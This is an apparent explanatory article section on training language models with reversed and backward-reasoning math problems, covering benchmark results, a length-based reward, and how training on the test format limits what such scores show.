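The best evidence that training with reversed problems helps is Llama3.1-8B's result on MGSM, by far the largest of the six sets. The model scored 41.4% after training with reversed problems, 36.1% with duplicates and 36.9% without training. But Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse on MGSM with reversed problems than with either alternative. Overall, the evidence for a benefit is weak. It also doesn't show whether training closes the gap, because Zhao and colleagues scored the trained models only on original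 problems.

### Choosing when to work backwards

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method that trains a model to choose between forward and backward reasoning. They first fine-tuned four models on solutions of both kinds, starting with easier problems. Then they used reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing the direction that suits the problem and another for the answer. For a correct answer of length L, where M is the maximum length, the second reward is

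cos(πL / 2M).

This is close to 1 for a very short answer and falls to 0 at the limit, so the model also learns to be brief.

They tested the models on subsets called GSM8K-B, MATH-500-B and AIME-B, where B stands for "backward". These subsets contain the original problems mentioned earlier that suit working backwards, not reversed problems. For example, one might read, "Mia gives away half her marbles, then loses three, and has five left. How many did she start with?" The solver works back from the five, but the problem isn't reversed, because nobody has swapped its answer with one of the given numbers. The table shows scores before and after training.

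| Model | GSM8K-B | MATH-500-B | AIME-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 65.2 → 86.0 | 73.8 → 76.3 | 25.0 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.8 → 89.9 | 80.0 → 82.5 | 25.0 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4 → 94.9 | 89.4 → 92.5 | 50.0 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.4 → 94.9 | 91.3 → 93.8 | 58.3 → 66.7 |

The percentages fit subsets of 79, 80 and 12 problems. So Qwen3-14B went from seven to eight correct answers on AIME-B and gained two on each of the other subsets. The only large improvement was on GSM8K-B, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved about 16 more problems.

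Only the separate 300-problem test contains actual reversed problems, and they make up a third of it. Another third ask what conditions would lead to an intermediate result, and the rest concern a faulty solution. Across all three types combined, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 90.3% to 93.0%, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's from 75.3% to 82.3%. The training data contained the same three types, so the models had practised the format.

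Liu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model in the same way on forward solutions alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning to work backwards and how much from extra training and the reward for short answers. Their results after each stage suggest that reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-14B's score on the full AIME test from 66.7% to 61.7%, and reinforcement learning only brought it back to 66.7%.

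### When models have practised the test

Reversed problems tell us less about a model that has trained on them. The test relies on the assumption that shortcuts for ordinary problems will fail when the unknown changes. But a model trained on 110,000 reversed problems may have learned shortcuts for those too. For instance, when a story gives a total and asks for a price, the model could have learned to divide the total by whatever number of items is left.

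The questions in GSM8K-Backward, the test set from Yu and colleagues, follow the same two templates as MetaMath's training data, so a MetaMath model's score on it partly reflects familiarity with the format. Guo and colleagues' test doesn't use these templates, but its GSM8K problems still have the same kinds of story as the training data.

Newer models may also have trained on reversed problems, since Yu and colleagues released their data publicly and anyone can generate more with a few lines of code. DeepSeek-R1-32B does equally well on original and reversed GSM8K problems, perhaps because it has a better grasp of how quantities are related than older models did, or perhaps only because it trained on more examples of both. Outsiders can't easily tell which without the training data.

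Models can gain a real skill from practice, as students do when they learn to work backwards. The important question is how far that skill extends. Researchers could test this with unusual reversals, such as hiding a relation ("twice as many") instead of a number, or hiding a number that appears several times in the calculation.

Failures, however, become more informative after such training. If a model has been trained on thousands of reversed problems and still fails clear, easy ones whose originals it solves, unfamiliarity with the format is no longer a good explanation.
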